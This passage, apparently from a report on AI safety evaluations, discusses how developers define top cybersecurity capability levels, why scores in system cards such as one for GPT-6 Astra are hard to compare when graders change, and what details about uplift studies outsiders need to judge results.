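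OpenAI similarly defines its most serious level of cybersecurity capability in words. Under the first of its two conditions, a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Evaluators have to decide which test results would show that.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that readers generally shouldn't compare its latest scores directly with those in earlier cards, because its policies, graders and data sets change. The warning is about tests of how safely models respond to difficult requests, but biology tests would have the same problem if their grader changed.

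Outsiders often lack the details they need to judge such results. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that model cards can leave it unclear whether participants in an uplift study had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or wrote a detailed plan. Developers have a reason to withhold details that could help an attacker, but the time limit, the number of participants, the type of grader and the grader's agreement with experts usually reveal little about how to cause harm. Some of the researchers suggested giving only trusted reviewers access to more sensitive material, such as the rubric.
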